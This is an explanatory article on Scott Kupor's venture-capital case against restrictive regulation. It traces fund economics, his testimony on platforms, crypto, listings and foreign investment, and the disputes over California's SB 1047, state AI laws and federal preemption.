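# Scott Kupor's venture-capital case against restrictive AI regulation

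## Scott Kupor's career and his argument from venture capital

Scott Kupor is an American venture capital executive who has directed the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, since July 2025. Before that he spent about sixteen years at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley investment firm also known as a16z, as its first employee and later its managing partner. Venture capital is money that investors put into young, risky companies in exchange for part ownership. Kupor has spent much of his career explaining to entrepreneurs and to Congress how that business works and what it needs from the law. His central claim about regulation is that rules meant to restrain large companies often protect them, because only large companies can afford to comply and investors stop funding their rivals. His former firm has made a related case against many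 proposed rules for artificial intelligence.

Kupor studied public policy and then law at Stanford, finishing in 1996. He clerked for a federal appeals judge, then became an investment banker at Credit Suisse, where he worked on initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. In 1999 he joined Loudcloud, an early cloud-computing startup that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had co-founded. Loudcloud went public in 2001, after the dot-com crash. Kupor told the podcast host Barry Ritholtz (2019), in *Transcript*, that the stock market was the best source of capital at the time. The company sold much of its business in 2002, renamed itself Opsware and turned to software. Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2007.

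Kupor went with Andreessen and Horowitz when they opened their venture firm in 2009. The Origins podcast episode *Building a venture firm w/ Scott Kupor (a16z)* (2024) credits him with managing the firm's growth from $300 million to more than $30 billion. He chaired the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, from May 2017 to May 2018, and testified to the Senate on foreign investment during that term. President Trump chose him for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in December 2024. He left the firm and gave up some of his holdings to take the post, which includes bringing technologists into government to work on AI.

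Kupor has said little at length about AI regulation. His direct statements are short posts, including one from December 2025 on state AI laws. The policy articles listed under his name on a16z crypto, the firm's site for digital currencies, date from 2018 to 2020 and deal mostly with tokens, securities law and large platforms. The detailed argument about AI comes from the firm. *The Precautionary Empire*, for instance, attacks SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The firm argues that lawmakers who failed to rein in a few powerful platforms now treat every new technology as though it were one of them. Kupor's own contribution, made earlier and about other industries, is an account of how investors decide what to fund and how regulation affects that decision.

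### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture fund pools money from limited partners, most of which are university endowments, foundations and pension funds. A general partner manages the fund, chooses the companies, and buys and holds shares in them. In *Secrets of Sand Hill Road* (2019), his guide to venture capital for entrepreneurs, Kupor explains that these companies are poorly suited to bank loans because they don't expect to generate cash soon and may well fail, while banks usually want their principal back within three to five years. *Secrets of Sand Hill Road (Venture Capital and How to Get It)* (2019), a review on the investing blog 25iq, quotes that passage and the book's main figures.

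Kupor writes, in an excerpt from the book that his colleague Andrew Chen reprinted in *Why startups are hard*, that a company often takes ten years or more to be sold or go public, while failures become apparent early. A fund therefore loses cash for years before any comes back. The general partner keeps part of the profit, often 20 to 30 percent, as carried interest. If a stake bought for $10 million sells for $60 million, a partner with a 20 percent share stands to receive $10 million of the $50 million gain, though losses on the fund's other investments could still cancel that amount.

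Most of those other investments disappoint. According to Kupor's book, as quoted by 25iq, about half of a typical fund's investments lose some or all of the money. Another 20 to 30 percent return a few times the stake, and 10 to 20 percent are "home runs" that the investor expects to return ten to one hundred times. Kupor described the middle group less favorably to Ritholtz, saying those companies give back a little money, but not enough for the fund to earn an adequate return. The size of its winners separates a great fund from a decent one. Chen, drawing on slides by another a16z colleague, reports that funds returning more than five times their money lose on about the same share of investments as funds returning two or three times.

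Kupor told the Fortune journalist Polina Marinova (2019), in *Scott Kupor Demystifies the Venture Capital Funding Process in New Book*, that he asks how a startup could come to be worth $5 billion, which he took to mean yearly revenue of $300 million to $400 million. He has no use for a company with a safe path to a modest size. Anything that limits a startup's best possible outcome, including regulation, therefore matters more to a venture capitalist than it would to a bank.

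An invented fund shows how much more. Suppose a general partner puts $100 million into 20 companies, $5 million in each, with these results:

| Outcome | Companies | Return from each | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Modest success | 8 | $10 million | $80 million |
| Large winner | 2 | $110 million | $220 million |
| Whole fund | 20 | | $300 million |

The fund triples its money, for a profit of $200 million. If a new rule stops one of the two large winners, the fund returns $190 million and its profit falls to $90 million, even though the other 19 companies do exactly as well as before. Assuming all the money goes in at the start and comes out after ten years, the yearly return drops from about 11.6 percent to 6.6 percent. If the rule stops a modest success instead, the fund still returns $290 million, and if it stops a failure, the result doesn't noticeably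 change.

The example assumes that the blocked company returns nothing, that the rule arrives too late for the fund to invest the $5 million elsewhere, and that the rule helps no other company. It also leaves out fees and uses a larger middle group than Kupor's figures suggest. The result depends most on the assumption that the rule blocks a winner. A rule that stopped one company in twenty at random would cost this fund $15 million on average, not $110 million.

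When a rule costs companies money without stopping any of them, the timing of the cost matters as well as its size. If compliance took $1 million out of the return from each of the ten survivors, the fund would still receive $290 million. But $1 million is a fifth of what each company had to start with, and a company that must spend it in the first year may never become a winner.

### From rare winners to light rules

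Kupor linked fund returns to regulation most directly in October 2018, before the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The commission was examining the market power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, and whether to examine their purchases of smaller firms more closely. Kupor (2019), in *On Startups, Platforms, and Innovation*, defended the platforms as useful to startups, which could find customers by advertising on them instead of building their own sales channels. He also defended the purchases. Fifteen or twenty years earlier, he said, about half of the venture-backed companies that paid off did so through a stock-market listing and half through a sale to another company; by 2018, sales made up 80 to 90 percent. If regulators slowed those sales, limited partners would get less cash back and have less to put into the next fund. He disclosed that his own firm had profited from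 such deals.

Kupor also argued more generally that regulation can strengthen the companies it targets, because they are often the only ones that can afford to comply. He said venture capitalists "won't finance new businesses where the incumbents have perceived regulatory advantages," so potential competitors never get started. In the same testimony, he acknowledged that the free market does not always work and that government has a role when it fails. But he advised caution in a fast-moving market, citing cloud computing, which had weakened the dominance of the big business-software suppliers without a regulator's help.

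The mechanism is plausible, and the invented fund shows why an investor would respond to it. But the testimony contains little evidence for it. Kupor named no rule that had this effect and did not estimate how many companies went unfunded. He cited one statistic, that the US share of the world's venture capital had fallen from 90 percent to just over half in twenty years, and connected it with foreign governments' friendlier policies. A few months later, he told Marinova that the whole market had also grown a lot. One would expect the US to have a smaller share of a much larger total as other countries develop their own venture industries, so the decline does not show that American rules drove anyone away.

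A fund's loss can also differ from the public's. If a rule stops one company, another may serve the same customers, perhaps with a different investor. Kupor told Ritholtz that each round of financing is largely a zero-sum game, in which one venture firm gets the deal and the others miss it. The $110 million missing from one fund's accounts may end up in someone else's. It may also be a real loss if nobody else would have built the product, but the fund's calculation is the same in both cases.

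A fund's accounts also do not record harm to outsiders. The fund can lose only its stake in a company, $5 million in the example, while the people injured by a bad product may lose far more. A company that grows fast by passing its costs on to others looks like any other winner until a court or a regulator makes it pay. Harms may also be as lopsided as returns. If one company in twenty does nearly all the damage, then by the same arithmetic a rule that stops that company is worth a great deal, even if it somewhat hinders the other nineteen. The rarity of winners is a reason to care which companies a rule stops, but it does not determine how strict the rule should be.

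The part of the argument about fixed costs survives these objections. A compliance bill that is trivial for a large firm can use up a serious share of a seed-stage company's money. But the natural remedy is a rule that scales with company size or exempts young companies, which is quite different from having few rules. It is also mostly what Kupor asked for when he went into detail.

### Where he wanted rules

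Kupor wrote about cryptocurrency in 2018, when Congress was considering the new technology. He had a financial interest in the subject because, besides his work at a16z, he managed a $300 million fund that invested only in crypto. The legal question was whether a digital token counts as a security, like a share, in which case its seller must follow federal disclosure law. Kupor and Chokshi (2018), in *Analogies, the Big Picture, and Considerations for Regulating Crypto*, answered with a 1946 Supreme Court case about Florida orange groves. The Howey company had sold plots of orange trees together with a contract to tend them and market the fruit. The oranges were not securities, but the court held that the arrangement was one because buyers had put in money and expected a profit from the efforts of others.

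By analogy, someone who pays for tokens in a network that does not yet exist relies entirely on its promoter, so securities law should apply. Once the network works and no single party controls it, the token is more like the orange. Kupor and Chokshi argued that added layers of compliance at that stage "could halt these innovations altogether," because the software has to complete transactions in milliseconds.

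This puts the heaviest rules at the beginning, which is nearly the opposite of the principle a16z later adopted for AI, that the law should punish harmful uses and not restrict the building of models. The two positions can be reconciled, because the worry in 2018 was about buyers who had only a promoter's word to rely on, and they are most exposed before anything has been built. Still, the 2018 position shows that Kupor did not object on principle to regulating a technology in development.

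He also saw a gap in his own scheme. Between the promise and the mature network, people trade the token while insiders still know more than the public. Kupor (2018), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap for Individual (Retail) Crypto Investors*, proposed borrowing two restrictions from the stock market. A lock-up stops insiders and large early shareholders from selling, generally for six months after a listing, and a cap limits how much they may sell in any three-month period. Programmers could write both into the token itself, so enforcing them would not require lawyers. Such early investors include venture funds, so the proposal would have somewhat restricted funds like his own. A month later he told the House Agriculture Committee that "appropriate regulation in cryptonetworks is very important"; Kupor (2019), in *On Crypto and Its Implications for American Technology Innovation*, asked for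 a framework that would give companies certainty and protect individual investors.

### The 2021 testimony on stock market listings

Kupor gave his fullest statement of what he wanted from lawmakers in May 2021, before a House subcommittee on capital markets. In *On Going Public*, Kupor (2021) told the members that the United States had averaged roughly 300 IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000 but only 108 a year from 2001 to 2016. Companies with less than $50 million in annual revenue had gone from more than half of all IPOs to about a quarter. The median company had once listed about six and a half years after its founding, but companies now waited ten years or more. Over two decades, the number of listed companies had halved in the United States and risen by half in other developed countries. The year 2020 was an exception, with close to 500 IPOs, but half of those were special purpose acquisition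 companies (SPACs), also called blank-check companies, which raise money on the stock market and then look for a private business to take public through a merger.

He saw harm to jobs, since companies that go public add more employees than those that stay private, and to ordinary savers. Microsoft listed in 1986 at a value of $350 million and was worth more than $1.8 trillion by 2021, so anyone with a brokerage account could have shared in nearly all of that growth. Facebook listed at around $100 billion, and its public shareholders had made about 8.5 times their money. To match Microsoft's growth after listing, it would have to reach $500 trillion, more than the value of all the world's listed shares. Most of Facebook's early growth had gone to institutions and wealthy individuals, whom the law allows to make private investments. Microsoft and Facebook are two of the most successful companies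 in history, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical listings, but the change in who gets the early gains is real.

Some of his remedies would loosen the rules. The 2012 JOBS Act lets "emerging growth companies" skip certain disclosure and audit requirements for their first five years after going public. Kupor wanted some of those exemptions to last ten years. He also wanted to let small companies choose where their shares trade and let mutual funds hold more than 10 percent of a newly listed company's tradable shares.

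Some of his other proposals would have added regulation. He asked Congress to make investors disclose large short positions, bets that a share price will fall, because some short sellers spread false information about small companies while hiding their own stake in the result. On SPACs, he cited research by Michael Klausner and Michael Ohlrogge showing that the shares tend to lose a third of their value or more within a year of the merger. He wanted Congress or the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to settle what liability SPACs bear for their optimistic forecasts and to consider requiring more disclosure of what their sponsors earn. He also suggested that the SEC might need more resources to review offerings promptly. At the hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Going Public* (2021), he declined to say how strict the liability standard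 should be but insisted that it be the same for SPACs and ordinary IPOs. His position was close to that of the consumer advocates on the panel, who wanted the stricter standard for both.

Kupor's written testimony set aside the question of why listings had fallen as "beyond the scope of this hearing." The question matters because lighter rules will bring companies back only if heavy ones drove them away. Bill Huizenga, the subcommittee's senior Republican, blamed compliance and quoted an SEC estimate that going public costs $2.5 million, plus $1.5 million a year afterward. The initial cost is about 0.7 percent of the $353 million that the average IPO raised in 2020. The annual cost is not trivial for a company with $50 million in revenue, since it equals 3 percent of that revenue.

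When members pressed him at the House Financial Services Committee hearing, Kupor gave regulation a smaller role. He agreed that disclosure duties can deter a private company from listing and that the audit requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act burden small companies. But he called regulatory burdens "a little bit of an up-front cost" and thought the harder problem came after listing, because few analysts follow a small public company, few people trade its shares, and it can be "very lonely." Usha Rodrigues, a law professor at the University of Georgia, agreed at the same hearing and added that staying private had become easy because private equity and venture firms were investing so freely. Kupor had told Marinova much the same in 2019, when he said that capital was no longer scarce and that large late-stage investors made it possible to put off a listing. These are judgements by people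 who know the market rather than measurements of how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that regulation was one cause among several and, on Kupor's own account, probably not the largest.

If Rodrigues is right, some of Kupor's remedies work against each other. Kupor wanted to make listing easier, but he also wanted more individuals to be able to invest in private companies and the funds that back them. That would help small savers share in early growth, but it would also send more money into private markets and give companies another reason to stay private. *CAP Testimony Before the House Financial Services Committee* (Center for American Progress, 2025) makes this objection to 36 later bills, most of which aimed to loosen limits on selling private investments to the public. Alexandra Thornton, who testified for the centre, a left-leaning think tank, argued that ever-wider exemptions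 had let opaque private markets grow at the expense of public ones. She wanted companies worth a billion dollars, or with more than 250 employees, to make the same disclosures as listed companies. That would also push businesses towards public markets by making it less attractive to stay private.

Thornton's other concern was risk to households, which would be buying into companies that need not publish audited accounts, often on worse terms than larger investors get. Kupor had anticipated some of this. He suggested confining the wider access to professionally managed, diversified funds, and perhaps limiting individuals to 10 or 20 percent of a fund's money, so that institutions would have vetted the manager first. Diversification protects a saver from the failure of any one startup, but it does not make an average fund a good one. Ritholtz read Kupor a finding from Kupor's own book that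 over the ten years to 2017 venture capital as a whole had returned 1.6 percentage points less than the Nasdaq index. Kupor agreed, adding that the gap between strong and weak performance could reach 35 to 40 points. A small saver who bought into the average venture fund would have earned less than one who bought the index, and would have waited much longer to get the money out.

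## SB 1047, later state AI laws and the call for a single federal rule

Kupor argued to the FTC in 2018 that regulation tends to protect large companies, and in July 2024 the founders of a16z based a political program on that idea. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", meaning startups as opposed to the established giants of Big Tech. They accused the giants of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company helps shape rules that newcomers cannot meet. They promised to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party.

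Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at a16z, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that the law should punish people who use AI to commit fraud or violate civil rights, but should not regulate how models are built. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. Perault thought existing laws already covered most harmful conduct, though prosecutors might need training and money to apply them to AI.

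The hammer is a convenient example, since American law does control how companies design aircraft and test medicines. It does so because one failure can kill many people, and punishment afterwards comes too late for them. Whether AI models are more like hammers or aircraft depends on how much damage a single model could do. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, doubts that one could do much. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, he told Perault that models mostly repeat information anyone could find with a search engine, and that they could work alone for a few hours at most, on very simple tasks. The claim about working alone is out of date, since by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

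There is no public record of Kupor taking part in this campaign. The founders signed the agenda, and the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed its main letter on SB 1047. The a16z staff profile *Collin McCune* describes McCune as in charge of political strategy. The investor Anjney Midha argued against an early draft in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, and the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA House* credits another partner, Martin Casado, with leading the fight. Kupor was still at the firm and the argument resembles his own, but that does not establish whether he helped write it or what he thought of the bill.

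### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied mainly to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill required the developer to test, before releasing such a model, whether it could cause or enable "critical harm," which meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It also required the developer to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor and certify the risks to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The bill did not require a license to train or release a model.

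In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two investment firms on July 1 that the bill did not cover startups and that the large labs had already publicly promised to do this kind of testing. a16z (2024) replied on August 2 that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless," because several startups it funded had raised well over that amount to train their models.

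Such startups exist, but they are rare. In an August 6 letter opposing the bill, the NVCA (2024), the trade body that Kupor had chaired six years earlier, said that more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion so far that year. That is an average of about $36 million each for all purposes. A few very large deals pull that average up, so the typical startup raised less, and very few can have had $100 million to spend on training a single model.

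In its letter, the firm also warned that the thresholds would cover more companies over time. It counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations and noted that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of a model the bill already covered. The three models had used that much in their original training, for which the threshold was more than three times as high. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached that higher threshold. At fourfold annual growth the largest models would soon reach it, but models that were cheap to train would still have been exempt under the cost test.

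The firm had a stronger point about fine-tuning, because that test had no minimum cost and could have covered a startup adapting someone else's model. Amendments later in August added a $10 million minimum.

### Liability, "reasonable assurance" and shutdown

a16z had said publicly that the bill would expose startups and their founders to civil and sometimes criminal liability. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers could not be a crime. The firm accepted that perjury requires willfulness. Its objection was that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that are very hard to predict, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. That is a fair criticism of the certificates, which might have become long and useless. It does not show that anyone would have gone to prison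 for a bad forecast.

Wiener pointed out that injured people can already sue developers under ordinary tort law. He said the bill added only lawsuits by the state attorney general, and only when a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That reply is weak for the harms at issue, since someone injured in a cyberattack on a hospital has no contract with the developer. But the bill's penalties were new, at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have owed $10 million and then $30 million.

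The bill also required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It specified only that this did not mean certainty, and a16z complained that auditors had no standard tests to judge by. The NVCA went further, saying developers would have to certify that a model was "entirely free of potential hazards." It quoted a duty to exclude any "hazardous capability," a phrase missing from the provisions a16z had quoted four days earlier. The NVCA seems to have been working from an older draft with a harsher standard. The newer wording was still vague, but courts have long applied the word "reasonable" in negligence law and could have done so here once they had some cases to learn from.

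Wiener and a16z disagreed about shutdown because they read the bill differently. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Wiener said the duty applied only to models in the developer's control and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. a16z read the amendment as exempting developers only from shutting down modified versions, not copies of the original. If so, the bill needed clearer wording. a16z also worried that startups building products on large models might "suddenly lose access" if the attorney general obtained an order against the developer. Redrafting could not have removed that risk, because it comes with any power to shut a model down.

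The August amendments met several of these complaints. They dropped the new agency and the criminal penalty for perjury, and they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," the standard used in negligence law. The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That is close to a16z's view that the law should regulate how AI is used. His objection about model size conflicts with a16z's position, because a bill that reached smaller models would have covered many more startups.

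Some critics thought the firm had argued in bad faith. *Lies and deception*, an article in Garrison Lovely's newsletter, noted that a16z had told President Biden in 2023 that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their outputs, had been "resolved." Casado later retracted the claim. The article acknowledged that other critics had made a reasonable case against SB 1047, and a16z's record elsewhere does not determine whether its objections to the bill were sound.

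### What compliance costs a startup

Suppose a rule costs every AI company $300,000 a year. A startup with $2 million in the bank would spend 15 percent of it on compliance in the first year. If it already spends $100,000 a month, the extra $25,000 means its money runs out after 16 months instead of 20, perhaps before it has a product to show investors. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, $300,000 is 0.06 percent of revenue. This is the disadvantage that Kupor and his former colleagues describe.

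A size threshold would remove the startup's direct cost. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing directly, though it may still pay indirectly through higher prices. If it spends $400,000 a year on access to the large company's model, and that company raises its prices enough to recover the whole $300,000 compliance cost, prices rise by 0.06 percent and the startup pays another $240. If compliance cost a hundred times as much, $30 million, the startup would pay $24,000 more. That is 1.2 percent of its money, much less than the original 15 percent.

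Other indirect costs are harder to quantify. A startup may need a lawyer to find out whether a law applies to it. Investors may hesitate to back a company that plans to grow past the threshold, which matters to a fund that depends on a few very large winners. Appenzeller and Perault prefer thresholds based on revenue to ones based on training spending, because a company can spend $100 million on training before it has earned anything. Appenzeller said that some startups had done so within their first year. A company with $500 million in revenue has already succeeded, and he said that rules at that level might be "a speed bump" but would not kill a company. He knew of one company with only tens of employees that reached that rate of revenue after about 15 months of sales. It could easily afford outside lawyers but would be short of staff to do the compliance work.

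Revenue, however, measures a developer's ability to pay, not the danger of its models. LawAI (2025), a legal research group, told California's working group on frontier AI that thresholds based on computing power are a good first filter for deciding which models to cover, if lawmakers combine them with exemptions and tiers of duties. A law can use computing power to identify models that might be dangerous and revenue to decide how much to require of their developers.

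The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed too. a16z's own letter said that nearly every major developer had pushed back against SB 1047, which would be surprising if the bill had protected the largest developers from competition. Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies, sided with Little Tech in *AI for startups* (2024), a joint statement with a16z that November. Large companies may still favor some rules and oppose others. According to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026), OpenAI's top strategist was promoting a state-by-state route to AI law while its president helped to fund a political group that wants to preempt the states.

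### Kupor's post and the order against state laws

After SB 1047, a16z turned its attention to the number of state AI bills. It wanted federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Its paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposed that Congress govern the development of models, while states keep the power to punish harmful uses within their borders. This position was softer than leaving development unregulated, because the plan included a federal office to test for dangerous capabilities, such as evading human control, and would require developers of powerful base models to publish some basic facts about them.

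In mid-2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so senators who voted against it might still support another form of preemption.

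On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried another approach, Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also restricted broadband grants for states whose AI laws the administration disliked, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). The education research center NEPC put the broadband fund at $42 billion. *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, by the lawyers Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), says the order spared laws on children and on state governments' own use of AI.

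Kupor, who was running OPM by then, backed the order in a short post on X that drew an analogy with the internet. The post is his most direct statement on state AI laws, and he wrote it as a member of the administration that had issued the order. Others have explained the analogy more fully. R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* credits the internet's growth to a national framework that Congress created in 1996 and 1998, and a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* gives much the same account.

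The history of internet law supports a federal AI law better than it supports the executive order, because Congress passed the internet statutes. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but he can direct federal lawyers to challenge it in court and, if Congress has given him the discretion, attach conditions to grants. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported a week after the order that legal experts thought it was unlikely to succeed. The internet industry also kept growing under state rules. California began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2003, and every other state eventually passed its own version.

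The order had little visible effect at first. Fortune (2026) found no indication by mid-June that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under it, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before. By October there was a court fight over Colorado's AI law, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called the test case. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models," as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading members of both parties criticized it. In early December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still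 disagreed about preemption.

Colorado is the best example for those who want one national rule. Its governor, Jared Polis, warned that the state's own law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and asked Congress to preempt it, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. State lawmakers then delayed the law. But the example is awkward for a16z's principle of regulating use rather than development, because the Colorado law mainly concerns uses, such as automated decisions about jobs and loans. Thousands of small companies use AI this way, while only a handful train the largest models. A rule on use can therefore burden more startups than a rule on development with a high threshold, unless the rule on use only applies existing law, as Perault would prefer.

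Defenders of state action mostly accept that fifty sets of rules are a burden. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* concedes this but objects to disabling state safeguards with nothing to replace them. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that AI changes too fast for one legislature to manage and that several working at once will try more ideas. Mehta, in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, argues that the administration should delay its action against state laws and draw on the states' experience to develop federal legislation that could accompany preemption. Mehta's proposal seems the most sensible, and it is fairly close to the firm's own roadmap.

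### The laws that states passed instead

California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws on frontier models, the most capable of their time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

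| Law | In effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The full duties in California and New York fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the kind of threshold a16z said it preferred. Smaller companies that train frontier models in California still have to publish some information and report serious incidents. The laws are also more alike than the term "patchwork" implies. When Governor Kathy Hochul revised New York's bill, she replaced its text with language copied almost word for word from SB 53, according to people who described the revision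 to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours will usually also meet California's deadline, although the Illinois audits are a separate expense.

No study has measured what these laws cost startups. Weinberg calls compliance "a rounding error" for the large AI companies and has seen no systematic evidence that state laws have slowed innovation. That is an opinion, and two of the three laws had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. The opposing evidence is investors' accounts of what founders tell them. Appenzeller described seven-person companies, made up mostly of people with computer science doctorates, for whom writing a single impact report would be a serious delay. That is believable, but a company like that would have far less than $500 million in revenue.

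California's rules may get stricter. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that in November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and emergency power for the state to shut AI systems down. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown provision. If the new power covers models that other businesses depend on, a16z's earlier warning about startups losing access will apply to this proposal.

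A single federal rule would spare startups the work of following many state laws, but they would still need it to be predictable, and federal control in June 2026 was not. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced ones. They returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of what amounts to a licensing system, although the president's order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. A startup that had built its product on either model would have had to switch to another or go without for nearly three weeks, and no revenue threshold would have protected it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in remarks posted by the advocacy group Encode, doubted that barriers to release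 would address the worst risks, many of which come from how companies use their models internally.

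## Open-weight models, foreign capital and competition with China

Kupor made his fullest argument about China in response to a bill that was also motivated by national security, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. The Senate Banking Committee was considering it in January 2018. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, could already review deals that gave a foreign buyer control of an American company. The bill would also let it review smaller stakes in companies with "critical technology." Kupor testified for the NVCA, which feared that the bill would also cover venture funds with foreign investors.

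### Kupor's case for foreign money

Kupor (2018) began *CFIUS Reform* with the competition for capital. He argued that if the United States obstructed foreign investors, they would fund companies elsewhere, and other countries would gain the jobs and perhaps the defense technology. He noted that the US share of the world's venture capital had fallen to 54 percent, a decline he also cited before the FTC later that year. China had attracted $35 billion of venture investment in 2016 and hosted six of that year's ten largest deals.

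He also argued that foreign limited partners do not learn startups' secrets. Their contracts entitle them to regular financial reports and a share of the returns, but not to information about the startups' technology. A general partner who sits on a startup's board must keep that company's secrets and would lose money if they leaked. At a fund's annual meeting, a founder might tell the limited partners that the company is using machine learning to look for a drug that slows aging, but would not explain how the technology works.

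Kupor's last objection was that CFIUS clearance could take four months or more, while investors often settle a funding round in weeks or days. He imagined a startup selling 20 percent of itself for $50 million, with a foreign corporation paying $12.5 million of that for a 5 percent stake. If the corporation had to wait for CFIUS approval, it would probably miss the deal. A fund could not tell CFIUS whether any of the companies it will back would have critical technology, because it raises its money before most of them exist.

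Of the 8,076 US venture deals in 2017, 260, or 3.2 percent, included at least one Chinese investor. Those deals were worth $9.3 billion, about 11 percent of the year's total, but that figure includes money from all their investors, and Kupor thought the Chinese share was less than half. He also estimated that Chinese limited partners supplied under 5 percent of the money in American funds. These figures make the threat look small, but they also imply that the industry would have lost little capital by shutting out Chinese investors. His argument about lost capital is stronger for investors from places like Western Europe and Singapore, and he asked Congress to make it easier to exempt friendly countries.

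In written answers printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), Kupor predicted that nearly all companies would use AI within five to ten years, much as they use databases. He argued that if Congress listed AI as a critical technology, CFIUS would have to review a large part of the economy. He wanted lawmakers to define the "key use cases" that could threaten national defense. His approach to AI was close to a16z's later principle of regulating use.

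### The security case and the law that followed

Senator John Cornyn, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same hearing that China used minority stakes in young companies to gain access to their technology, trade secrets and staff before export controls applied. In *CFIUS Reform*, Mulvenon (2018), a specialist in Chinese industrial espionage, described investment as one part of a state strategy that also included subsidies, joint ventures and espionage. Kupor had reassured the senators that most Chinese investors were family offices or private internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but Mulvenon said that no company in China could refuse if the government wanted its technology. He cited Neurala, an American AI startup that took Chinese investment after early funding from the Defense Department.

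Mulvenon's point weakens Kupor's distinction between private and state money. The small number of deals offers little reassurance either, since a stake in one important company could matter more than the other 259 deals combined. But Mulvenon's evidence did not concern limited partners. The Neurala case was an investment in the company itself, and many of his other examples were licensing deals and joint ventures by large companies such as AMD and Qualcomm. Kupor agreed that startups taking money directly from foreign investors should have a defined process to follow. Senator Doug Jones asked him whether he knew of deals that had collapsed because of CFIUS, and Kupor said he knew of none in venture capital.

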